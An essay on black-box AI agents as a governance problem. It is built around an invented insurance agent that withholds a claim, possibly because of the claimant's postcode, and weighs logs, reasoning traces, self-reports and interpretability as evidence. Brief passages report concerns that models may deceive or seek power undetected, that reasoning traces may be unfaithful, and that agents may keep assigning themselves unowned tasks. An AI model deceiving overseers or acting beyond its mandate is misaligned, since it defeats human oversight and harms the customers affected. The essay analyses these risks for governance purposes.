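# Black-box AI agents as a governance risk, and how far their reasoning can be explained

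## What a black-box agent is and what can be seen of it

A black-box AI agent is a system that takes actions in the world through steps that neither its users nor its developers can fully follow. The agents discussed here run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Where a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent pursues a goal over many steps, such as searching files, querying databases, sending messages or moving money, and uses the result of each step in the next. Its operators can often list what it did, but they can seldom say with confidence what caused it to take those actions rather than others.

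Businesses are adopting agents all the same. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, cites a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. IBM's *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, warns that explanations for an agent's actions may be imprecise or impossible to obtain. Whether an organisation can responsibly let such a system act is a question of governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that keep someone in charge of actions taken in the organisation's name. Answering it first requires knowing which parts of an agent's work are hidden, and from whom.

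### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer yields a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token} = i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

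The operator chooses the "temperature", $T$. A low value puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a higher value spreads it out. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the units it feeds into. Weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further by rewarding the outputs they want. This further training also teaches many recent models to write out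 intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It consists of tokens like any other output, and because the software feeds it back into the model, it can influence everything the model produces afterwards.

To make an agent, developers use software called scaffolding to connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a payment system. The model produces only text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, such as a database query, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then reasons about the next step towards its goal, and the cycle repeats. A run is everything one agent does on one task, from start to finish. Staufer and colleagues set a fairly low bar for what counts as an agent. Among other things, the system must reliably make at least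 three tool calls on its own, choose its own tools, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

In an invented case, a home insurer uses an agent to settle small claims for water damage. The agent's task is to check each claim against the policy and then pay it or withhold payment. In one run, the agent opens the claim form, which lists the claimant's address and postcode, the sum, and the cause of the damage. It queries the policy database and finds valid cover. It then searches the document store and finds photographs but no plumber's invoice. The model writes in its reasoning trace that the file is incomplete and that payment should wait. The agent then instructs the payment system to withhold the money and sends the claimant a letter citing missing documents.

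The invoice really is missing. But the claimant knows someone across the city whose claim the agent paid within a day with equally little documentation, and she suspects her postcode made the difference. She may be right, because the postcode was in the text the model processed, and anything in that text could have shifted the scores towards withholding payment.

### Why access to the weights does not answer her

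Even if the insurer had the model on its own computers and could inspect every weight, it would find no line of code that compares postcodes with a list. An engineer could search for such a line in claims software written by hand. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

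An engineer who has the weights, the exact input and the random draws can in principle replay the whole computation, but the result is an enormous quantity of unlabelled numbers. Sharkey and colleagues, reviewing work on the inside of neural networks, report that single units respond to several different kinds of feature, so the engineer can't simply look for a unit for postcodes and see whether it was active. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, have the same problem, and some representations in language models may stretch across several layers.

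A model may use a complicated mechanism even for a simple task. In modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, nine plus five makes two. People might do this by adding and carrying. Researchers trained a small model on the task and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. They understood this only in retrospect. Unlike modular addition, deciding whether a claim file is good enough to pay has no exact definition or known right answer, and the model that handles it is vastly larger.

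### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who needs to follow its steps from input to output and cannot, so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the gap in expertise between people who write code and people who do not, and the scale and form of machine-learning computation. She separated them because they call for different remedies.

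The insurance claim involves all of them. Secrecy is one obstacle because the insurer probably rents its model. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 23 were closed products, and nearly all depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A contract or a legal duty could make these companies disclose some of what they keep secret. Lack of expertise is another obstacle, because the claims manager might have every record of the run and be unable to understand it. Training or a hired specialist would help with that. But even with full disclosure and expert knowledge, the claims manager could not read the agent's reasons from the model's weights, because this difficulty lies in the computation itself.

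*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that technical opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, and that people exaggerate how far it rules out useful disclosure. Its first reason for the second claim is that researchers have rigorous methods for interpreting opaque models, for which it cites work that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2024. This seems too optimistic when applied to a single business decision, given that Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" towards most of its goals. The second, much stronger reason is that outsiders can scrutinise a system's objectives and training data without understanding its internals. For example, the insurer could publish the instructions it gave the agent and the share of payments withheld in each postcode.

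### What agents add

Burrell wrote about algorithms that classify and rank, which typically produce one output to explain. An agent's run may contain dozens of steps, and the step where things went wrong may come long before the one that did the damage. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia that March, points out that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant events took place earlier, in a tool call, a document search or a delegated subtask. Perhaps the plumber's invoice was in the store under a misspelt file name, so the search missed it. Every later step would then have followed sensibly from the failed search, and an explanation of the final decision alone would miss the cause. Users may also have no chance to step in. With five of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues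 found that users could not easily do so before the run ended.

General-purpose AI systems can also produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs, as Bengio and colleagues note, and the random draw of tokens is one reason. Small variations accumulate over a long run. If an agent takes its usual course at each of 40 steps with a probability of 0.98, and the steps are independent, it keeps to that course throughout in only $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%, of runs. Many departures will be harmless. But if an investigator reruns the claim and the agent pays it, this does not show that the first decision was a fluke, or that the postcode had nothing to do with it. Showing either would take many reruns with the postcode changed and everything else held fixed, and even these would show how the system tends to behave without establishing what caused the original decision.

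An agent may also hand a subtask to another agent, which uses a third company's software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain of responsibility as running from user to agent to skill (a packaged add-on ability) to tool to outside service, sometimes with a human approval in between. If the log contains only the last agent's call, an investigator knows which component acted but not which one triggered it. The companies involved often know just as little about each other's part in the system. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses configure their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use it, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

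### Four questions and four places to look

People who ask for an explanation of the withheld payment may want different things. The claimant wants to know why it happened and who will put it right. An engineer at the insurer mostly wants to know whether it will happen again. An insurance supervisor may start by establishing what happened. Evidence that satisfies one of them can be useless to another. This evidence can come from four sources.

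The execution log is the record of what the agent did. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual contents: actions, tool calls and their outputs, timestamps, identifiers and intermediate states. Good logs also include human approvals. The surrounding software can record all this as it happens, so the record of actions need not depend on anything the model writes about itself. The paper's method for turning logs into readable explanations separates what the agent sent to a tool from what the tool sent back. In the insurance case, this would separate the model's statement that the invoice was missing from the search result that supported it.

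The reasoning trace may be stored in the same file, but it is a different kind of evidence because the model generated it. A trace can sound convincing without being faithful, that is, without accurately describing what caused the action. Vineis and colleagues relay other researchers' warning that disclosing these traces may create an illusion of explainability. Many users never see the raw trace, because the developer decides who may read it. Ten of the 30 agents in the index displayed detailed records of their actions with the reasoning visible, and six displayed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit.

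A self-report is the account a model gives when asked afterwards why it acted. The model generates this account as new text, based on the question and whatever part of the run is still in its context. This process is not guaranteed to have access to what caused the action.

A mechanistic explanation describes how a model's internal representations and operations produced its output. It is the only one of the four that directly describes the computation in which a postcode could have had its effect. It is also the hardest to get and to check. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, says that one key challenge is distinguishing accurate accounts of a model's computation from stories that researchers have imposed on it.

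Applied to the invented claim, the four sources could yield the following at best.

| Source | What happened? | Why? | Will it recur? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The files opened, the search that returned no invoice, the order to withhold, the letter | Only what information the model had, including the postcode | Logs of many claims could show whether equally thin files fare worse in some postcodes | Who configured the agent, who approved the step and whose tool carried it out, if the log includes these |
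| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote before it acted | A stated reason, the missing invoice. A mention of the postcode would be a strong lead; its absence would prove little | A hint, if the model wrote down a general rule | Nothing |
| Self-report | A retelling to check against the log | A reason composed after the event | Little, since a second request may bring a different answer | Nothing |
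| Mechanistic explanation | Nothing beyond the log | Whether a representation of the postcode pushed the model towards withholding | Whether the same mechanism operates on other files | Nothing |

### Accountability, auditability and explanation

The last column is almost empty because responsibility comes from law, contracts and job descriptions, and evidence about a model cannot create it. Accountability means that someone must answer for an action and bear the consequences. A system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct what it did from trustworthy evidence. An explanation is a statement of causes. People often confuse these concepts when they argue about black-box agents.

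Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They use "accountability" in a narrower sense, to mean that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Their auditor asks which action the agent took, under what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and how far the record can be trusted. The auditor does not ask why the model chose the action. Nian and colleagues state that the audit concerns actions such as tool calls and approvals, not every internal state of the model. On this view, an agent could pass a thorough audit even if its decisions were never explained.

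That works for rules about conduct. If the insurer's rule is that no agent may withhold a payment without a claims handler's approval, a complete log shows whether the agent broke it. But if the rule is that a claimant's postcode must not influence the decision, compliance depends on what caused the decision, and the log of this one run cannot establish that, however complete it is. Nian and colleagues sensibly confine their framework to rules that a machine can check against the record, but this leaves out some of the rules that a claimant would care about most.

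Either explanation or accountability can exist without the other. The insurer could accept liability for everything its agent does and compensate the claimant without ever learning why the agent withheld her money. Or researchers might prove that the postcode was the deciding factor, while the insurer, the software vendor and the model's developer each blamed the other two. Jenkins and colleagues similarly note that logs and explanations support human oversight, but that the person in charge also needs the power to intervene, the authority to use it, and a procedure for doing so.

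A wrong explanation can be worse than none. IBM lists over-trust as a possible effect of wrong explanations, and the insurer's letter is an example. The reason given in the letter is a missing invoice, and anyone who opens the file can confirm that it is missing. The claimant sends the invoice, the insurer pays and closes her complaint, and nobody compares the postcodes.

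## The argument that an unexplained action is a failure of governance

Some critics of black-box agents would say that the insurer had already failed before the claimant opened her letter, whether or not her postcode mattered. It let a system withhold a customer's money when nobody could say why the system did so. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To govern an agent, someone must be able to answer for its consequential actions.
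2. To answer for an action, that person must be able to say why the agent took it.
3. With a black-box agent, nobody can say why it took its actions.
4. So nobody governs a black-box agent.

The argument has three premises: if someone governs the agent, then someone can answer for its actions; if someone can answer for its actions, then someone can say why it took them; and no one can say why it took them. It follows that no one governs the agent. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise or show that a phrase, most likely "answer for", changes its meaning from one premise to the next.

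### A failure already, or a risk to reduce

The conclusion is strong because it implies that governance has failed as soon as an agent takes a consequential action that nobody can explain, even if the action was correct and harmed no one. For example, governance would have failed if an agent paid a valid claim within a day and nobody could say why.

A weaker claim is that opacity is a risk. Opacity makes faults harder to find and unfair treatment easier to miss, so organisations should reduce it and limit what agents may do in the meantime. This claim allows for degrees of risk, so the insurer might tolerate an unexplained decision about £200 but forbid one about £200,000. Partial knowledge is also a problem for the strong claim. If the insurer knows some of the reasons the agent withheld the money, "nobody can say why" is no longer strictly true, and the argument needs another premise about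 how much knowledge is enough.

Some of the strongest language on the subject supports the weaker claim. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He was referring to future systems that would be central to the economy and national security, and which he thought might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wasn't calling for companies to withdraw the models they were already selling. He also opposed any legal duty to inspect the inside of models at that stage, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do. He preferred a duty to disclose safety practices.

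Amodei argues for understanding models mostly because of dangers that developers cannot rule out. Nobody designs the mechanisms that training produces in a model, so developers cannot meaningfully predict whether the model will deceive people or seek power. For the same reason, nobody can catch a model planning a deception, which makes it hard to find out how serious the danger is. Amodei thinks testing behaviour from the outside is unreliable for finding such dangers, and compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Looking inside the model would provide an independent check, though training the model on the results would spoil it. Anthropic aimed for such methods to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations for decisions.

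Such a check would assess a model's general tendencies. Even if it showed no tendency to deceive, the claimant might still not know why the agent withheld her money.

The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), an article by Tshilidzi Marwala, comes closer to the strong claim. Marwala considers AI systems that refuse people parole, credit or welfare payments. He argues that if nobody can explain a refusal, the person cannot meaningfully appeal, even though the system worked as intended. In his view, a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who holds that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Both arguments mainly concern public power, and neither is about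 agents in particular. Marwala's remedies include technical audits, explanations for the people affected and clear law on who is responsible, so he evidently thinks better institutions could solve much of the problem.

The bluntest versions of this argument come from companies with a commercial interest in it. In a TechRadar guest column, *Explainable AI is making black box models worthless in the agentic era*, an executive at the software vendor Digitate writes that organisations can no longer accept models whose logic remains hidden. He describes a cost-cutting system that reduces computing capacity at peak hours, and says such cases are not hypothetical but doesn't name one. Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems, calls opacity a liability for executives once AI influences a company's core work.

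### What executives say they want

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives involved in decisions about AI governance. They asked the executives what they needed in order to trust agents' decisions. "Transparent audit trails tracing agent logic and sources" were critical or highly critical for 76.1%, and 80.2% gave one of these ratings to automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper reports only the 40% who chose the top rating, so this figure is not comparable with the other two.

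The item about audit trails covers both a record of the agent's actions and the reasons behind them, which the argument needs to keep apart. An executive who wanted either one could have rated the item as critical. Elsayed and Jones conclude that governance professionals are becoming less concerned with the model's reasoning and more concerned with controlling the agent's actions. If they are right, many of the people who govern agents do not accept premise 2.

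The survey is weak evidence about executives in general. The paper does not state how, when, or in which countries the researchers recruited respondents. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Credo AI's *The State of AI Governance* (2026), which appears to draw on the same survey, reports 371 respondents and calls them senior leaders.

Other surveys also find unease, but it is hard to tell how much of it is about opacity. Dataiku commissioned a Harris Poll of more than 800 senior data executives in eight countries. FutureCIO reported that 52% had delayed or blocked agents because of concerns about explainability, yet only 19% always required agents to "show their work" before approval. In a Harvard Business Review survey covered by Fortune (2025), the leading barriers to wider adoption were cybersecurity and privacy (31%), the quality of data output (23%), unready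 business processes (22%) and limited infrastructure (22%).

In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), based on 950 business leaders, makes the stronger claim that most organisations are scaling AI "they cannot explain, measure or defend". However, Grant Thornton sells advice on this problem, and its respondents were rating how ready they were for an audit. A company with poor records could fail an audit even if it made the decisions with a simple spreadsheet.

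### Fairness to the person affected

The argument depends heavily on premise 2, that answering for an action requires explaining why the agent took it. People defend this premise by appealing to fairness and to the need to correct faults and assign responsibility. These reasons call for different kinds of explanation.

Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automated decisions by US government agencies, bases the argument on fairness. One of its examples concerns CBMS, a computer system that Colorado used to determine eligibility for food stamps and other benefits. A sixty-year-old woman loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts people as homeless even during a short stay in someone else's home, and homeless people can qualify for more food stamps. CBMS nevertheless classifies her as not homeless.

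The woman cannot tell what went wrong. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or the programmers may have written a rule that wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. CBMS also asked caseworkers whether an applicant was a "beggar", a question that neither federal nor state policy required, and the answer may have counted against her. Programmers had changed more than 900 rules while translating them into code. Citron points out that the remedy depends on the cause. A hearing can correct a mistake about the woman's circumstances, but if the programmers had in effect made a new rule, the public should have had a chance to comment on it.

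The insurance claimant is in a similar position. If the agent missed her invoice because of a misspelt file name, she should send another copy. If it demanded more documents from people in her postcode, another copy would get her the money but leave the unfair practice in place. She can't choose the right response without knowing which happened.

But people had written the rules in CBMS, which was not a neural network. It was a black box largely because its designers chose not to include audit trails, which would have recorded the facts and rules behind each decision. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) also identifies missing audit trails as a reason why people found automated benefit decisions difficult to challenge. Citron's example therefore supports a limited form of premise 2, in which an organisation must be able to state the facts and rules it used. Better records would have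 made that possible in Colorado. The insurer's log would supply the facts, but if the agent has learned to treat some postcodes differently, the log would not contain that rule, because nobody wrote it down.

In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended these ideas to automated scores for individuals, which are closer to an insurer's business. They wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and they wanted people to have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on wrong scores.

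### The right to explanation as a moral claim

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives these demands a philosophical basis. She argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which requires being able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and get mistakes or unfairness corrected. This interest is especially important when institutions hold power over people who can't reasonably avoid them. A home insurer may be one such institution, since mortgage lenders often require cover.

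For Vredenburgh, an interest supports a right only if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, if the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and if the burden the right imposes is tolerable. One objection is that evidence of wrongdoing would protect people just as well as an explanation, with less burden. She replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. He applied for a series of low-skill service jobs that he was qualified for, took personality tests as part of the applications, and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. This evidence was enough for Behm without an explanation, but Vredenburgh points out that most people in his position don't have a lawyer for a father. Unless someone tells them why a test or a credit score is supposed to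 be relevant, they will struggle to see what is wrong with using it.

The same holds for the missing invoice. The claimant has nothing to argue with if the insurer says only that a document is missing. If the insurer explained that it wanted the invoice as proof of the date of the damage, she could reply that her photographs are dated.

On this view, the insurer owes her an explanation based on rules. Vredenburgh defends a right to such explanations, arguing that decision-makers should state the relevant rules and why they are appropriate, and give general causal information about what people can do to get the outcome they want. She distinguishes between intentional explanations, which give the reasons that motivated a decision-maker, causal explanations, which give causes of any kind, and normative explanations, which give the reasons that count in favour of an action. She argues that holding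 decision-makers to account does not usually require an intentional explanation of a particular decision.

She chose this level of detail partly because a complete account of a complicated decision would be useless to most people, and a personalised one would be expensive to produce. She would therefore let an institution keep using a complex algorithm while explaining its decisions through simpler rules. Researchers can check such rules by testing how closely the rules' results match the algorithm's on new cases.

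This supports premise 2 less than one might expect from a defence of a right to explanation. The insurer could satisfy much of Vredenburgh's demand without tracing any of the model's computation. But a rule that is approximately true can leave out what the claimant is worried about. Suppose the insurer describes its practice as "no invoice, no payment" and tests this on 1,000 files without invoices. The agent withholds payment in 930 of them, so the rule is 93% accurate. If most of the other 70 claims come from the wealthier side of the city, the rule is a good summary but hides unequal treatment. A claimant who suspects discrimination needs to know what made the difference to the decision, and a summary of the system's usual behaviour may not show this.

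Other philosophers reject even the moral claim. *No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. It considers explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions as well as more general explanations. If the paper is right, fairness supports premise 2 only in special cases. Even on Vredenburgh's view, the claimant mainly has a right to know the insurer's rules and its reasons for them.

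### Finding and correcting the fault

Engineers need to know why an agent acted as it did because different causes need different repairs. If the search missed a misspelt file name, the insurer should fix the search. If the instructions were vague about what counts as proof, it should rewrite them. If the postcode influenced the decision, the insurer might remove it from the text the model receives. Repairing the wrong part would leave the fault in place and might lead people to think it was fixed.

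*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), an analytical paper by an independent researcher, gives a similar example from fraud detection. A model gives a transaction a risk score of 0.72. The company reviews only transactions that score at least 0.75, so this one goes through and later proves fraudulent. The model may have scored it wrongly, or the threshold may have been unsuitable for that type of transaction. The loss is the same in either case, but retraining the model would waste money if the threshold was the problem.

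Correcting faults doesn't require a complete explanation, though. The insurer could remove postcodes from a few hundred old files, run them again and see whether the gap between districts closes. If it does, the insurer has a useful repair without knowing how the model used the postcodes. If the gap remains, street names or details of the building may be giving the model the same information. There is a separate dispute over whether enough testing of this kind could make explanations unnecessary.

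The need for repairs also does not justify demanding an explanation of every action. An engineer has to understand the decisions that went wrong, and enough of the others to recognise a pattern. This supports the weaker conclusion that opacity is a risk because it makes repairs slower and less certain. It does not show that governance failed every time the agent correctly paid a claim for reasons nobody could state.

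### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally hold the operator of a machine responsible for what it does because the operator controls it and can foresee how it will behave. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming them then seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense, so there may be no one who deserves the blame.

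Agents could widen this gap by spreading a decision across several companies. Solozobov uses Mukherjee and Chang's phrase "accountability vacuum" to describe how responsibility disappears because the system operates with a degree of independence. In the insurance case, the insurer, the software vendor and the model's developer could each truthfully say that it never told the agent to consider postcodes.

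An explanation of the agent's action would not necessarily close the gap. Proof that the postcode was decisive would identify the cause of the decision, but it would not show that anyone could have foreseen it, and Matthias's problem is about foresight and control. Conversely, the insurer's directors may deserve blame even if nobody ever finds the cause, because they knew they couldn't predict the agent's behaviour in detail and still gave it power over customers' money. They had reasons for that choice, perhaps lower costs or faster payments, and anyone can ask them what those reasons were. Their reasons for deploying the agent may matter more to the question of blame than why it withheld one payment.

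### Liability without an explanation

Legal systems often assign responsibility without asking what motivated an action. Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm even if nobody proves they were careless. The keeper of a dangerous animal may have to compensate a person it bites, and the court need not know why the animal attacked. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employee's motives are never known. Owners can also be liable for neglecting a duty to inspect, maintain or supervise what they own.

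The claimant has an even simpler way to get her money. If her policy covers the damage and she has met its conditions, the insurer owes her the payment under the contract, whatever the agent's reasons for withholding it. She needs to show what the policy promises and what happened to her home.

Credo AI's *The Enterprise Buyer's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) likewise holds the organisation that deployed an agent accountable for problems the agent causes, not the model provider or the platform vendor. The guide is sales material from a governance software company and has no legal authority, but it shows how a rule about responsibility can work without any explanation of the agent's behaviour. Some of the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no human owner to stop them. Appointing an owner with the power to shut the agent down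 would address that fear directly.

Insurance can then spread the cost. An insurer sets a price mainly by estimating how often a type of harm will occur and how much it will cost, and it can learn both from past losses without knowing what caused each one. Agents are new, so there may be few past losses to learn from. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports the research firm Gartner's advice that companies consider dedicated AI insurance, because many traditional policies may exclude AI. A company without cover would still be liable for the harm but might not have the money to pay.

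These arrangements are compatible with premise 1. Even an organisation that relies heavily on automatic safeguards needs somebody who can answer for the agent's consequential actions, because someone has to set the limits and deal with whatever gets past them. Premise 2, however, is doubtful. If "answer for" means accepting responsibility and bearing the consequences, the insurer can answer for the agent's action without being able to say why the agent took it.

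### What compensation leaves undone

A defender of premise 2 can reply that compensating people for harm isn't enough. Compensation doesn't correct the fault or show the next person what to contest, and some losses are difficult to repair with money. In Marwala's example of parole, someone wrongly refused release cannot get the lost months back.

Liability is supposed to encourage companies to correct faults by making them pay for the harm they cause. It works badly when victims don't know they have been wronged. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly withholds £400 from each of 1,000 customers. If only 50 contest the decision and the insurer pays them in full, it spends £20,000 and keeps £380,000, so it has little financial reason to look for the fault. The other 950 customers may have received plausible letters about missing documents. An explanation that revealed the pattern would help them,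 while even a generous compensation scheme would not if it paid only people who complained.

The reply is good, but it changes the meaning of "answer for" to include giving an account of an action to the people it affected, as well as bearing the consequences. On that reading, premise 2 is close to true by definition, and premise 1 becomes the controversial one, because it is not obvious that governing an agent requires someone to give such an account of everything consequential it does.

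Some unexplained actions plausibly are failures of governance. People who lose money, liberty or a job because of a decision need to know the facts and rules behind it, and if they have grounds to suspect discrimination, they need evidence of what made the difference. The case for requiring an explanation seems much weaker when an agent chooses between two equally good suppliers of printer paper, even for a large order. An approved budget, a record of the purchase and a manager who answers for it seem to be enough. The argument therefore makes a strong case against letting an agent take an action that people have a right to contest if the organisation can't give them what they need to contest it, but it doesn't establish that every unexplained action is a failure of governance.

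### Whether anyone can say why

Whether the organisation can give them that depends on premise 3, the claim that nobody can say why a black-box agent took its actions. This is a factual claim about models and the methods for studying them, so arguments about fairness or responsibility can't settle it. Amodei makes a more careful claim, that nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why a generative model chooses one word over another. This leaves open how much people can know at a coarser level, which might be all a claims manager or a customer needs.

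Surveys of executives cannot test premise 3 either. Respondents may doubt that they could explain an AI incident because their records are poor, or be confident because they rely on false explanations. Testing the premise takes experiments in which researchers control what influences a model's output and then check whether that influence appears in the explanation.

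## Whether tested reliability can stand in for an explanation

Even if premise 3 is true and nobody can say why a black-box agent took its actions, the people in charge of it could still test how often it goes wrong. Medicine has long relied on this kind of knowledge. Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers worked out how it works, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades even though its mechanism remains uncertain. They could justify these prescriptions by showing that patients got better. The insurer might defend its agent similarly, by showing that it had settled thousands of claims correctly.

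An explanation can also do harm if people accept it in place of a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this belief was false. Where people understand little about causes, a plausible explanation of why something works may be less trustworthy than a record of its results. An organisation that rejects the more accurate of two systems because it cannot explain how that system works also exposes other people to more mistakes.

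### From a good record to a justified belief

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop this idea into a theory for medical AI called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff don't need to follow the calculation, but they need evidence that the program is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result is an artefact of how they built the model. The program's history of successes and failures and the judgement of experts also count as evidence.

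Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace tested reliability as a reason to trust a black box. A common way to explain a black box is to build a second program that shows which variables mattered, perhaps as a coloured map. But if users cannot follow the second program either, they have no more reason to trust it than the first. This is a good argument against accepting an untested explanation. Engineers can test explanations, though. If the second program indicates that a claimant's postcode made no difference, an engineer can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. By Durán and Jongsma's own theory, an explanation method that passed enough of these tests would deserve trust.

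*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises the work of the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who questions whether there is much of a black-box problem to solve. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. An organisation that wants interpretable systems in order to prevent discrimination might then do better to test for discrimination directly.

However, Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result but not in acting on it, a limit that matters a great deal for agents. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the algorithm's accuracy cannot settle which is right.

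An agent may act on a result without a doctor or anyone else reviewing it first. Tests might show that the insurer's agent is nearly always right about whether an invoice is missing, but they don't settle whether a missing invoice should delay payment to someone with a flooded kitchen. That depends on how to weigh fraud against hardship. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) warn in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that opaque systems can hide such judgements. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither patient nor doctor can find out what they are.

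### Whether people meet the standard

The insurer's human claims handlers are opaque too, yet they can refuse a claim without anyone examining how their brains reached the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to a standard that people could not meet. First impressions influence who gets a loan, and judges have wide discretion over which witnesses to believe, with which appeal courts are reluctant to interfere. People are also often wrong about their own motives. Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. If such an explanation must describe the internal process that produced a decision, judges could not give one for their own decisions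 either.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations, but want them in the terms people use with each other, such as beliefs, aims and reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour in these terms the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues think simple statements about what influenced an algorithm can serve the same purpose. For instance, a car insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They also argue that the stakes of a decision should determine how much scrutiny it gets, whoever makes it. Parole decisions need continuing checks on performance, while certification in advance may be enough for a system that recommends films.

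This is a good objection to any version of premise 2 that requires an account of an agent's computation. But it doesn't show that test results can replace reasons, because a claims handler with an excellent record still has to tell a customer why he refused her claim.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard that demands more explanation from algorithms than from people. One example is the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 in October 2018, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle received a false reading from a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. In intentional terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description omits the design flaw engineers most needed to know about, which let a single faulty sensor cause a disaster. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue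 that people should demand design explanations for algorithms because these are often available, while for most human decisions they are not yet available. People also control how they design algorithms, which makes them more responsible for the results.

The aircraft example works well for the parts of an agent that people designed. An investigator could discover that the claims agent relied on a single document search, with no check for misspelt file names, much as the aircraft relied on a single sensor. The example works less well for the language model, because knowing how many layers a network has explains very little about why it withheld one payment.

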